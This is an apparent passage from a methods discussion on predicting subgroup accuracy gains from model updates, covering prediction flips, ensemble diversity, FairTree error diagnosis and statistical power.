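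Even an accurate forecast of which predictions will flip may not show whether a group's accuracy will improve. If half of a certain kind of borrower repay, either prediction is right half the time, so predictions for these borrowers may flip often without changing the group's accuracy. The likelihood of a flip may therefore be more useful for estimating how many people a paired test will need than for predicting gains.

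**Predictive diversity** applies mainly to ensembles, and a developer has to train at least two networks to measure it. Schweighofer and colleagues linked it to uneven gains only in ensembles they had already built. A stronger test would be to measure diversity with two networks, predict each group's gain from an ensemble of ten, and then train the other eight to check the prediction.

The method in *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) might improve any of these forecasts by diagnosing a group's errors. It searches for subgroups on which a model performs differently, and distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low from errors that are only more scattered. Consistent errors suggest that a better-suited model could help. Scattered errors are harder to interpret, because one trained model isn't enough to tell whether they come from a shortage of data, which more examples could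 fix, or from irreducible noise.

To test a predictor fairly, researchers would have to record its forecasts before measuring the group gains from a series of updates. They should compare it with a simple alternative, such as assuming that every group's gain will equal the overall average. Organisations that keep their old models and training data could run this test on past updates.

The groups would have to be large, because a study of small groups could measure the gains too imprecisely and so reject a good predictor. Suppose true gains vary between groups with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each measured gain has a standard error of 2.7 points, as for group B. Even a perfect forecast of the true gains would then have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the measured gains.
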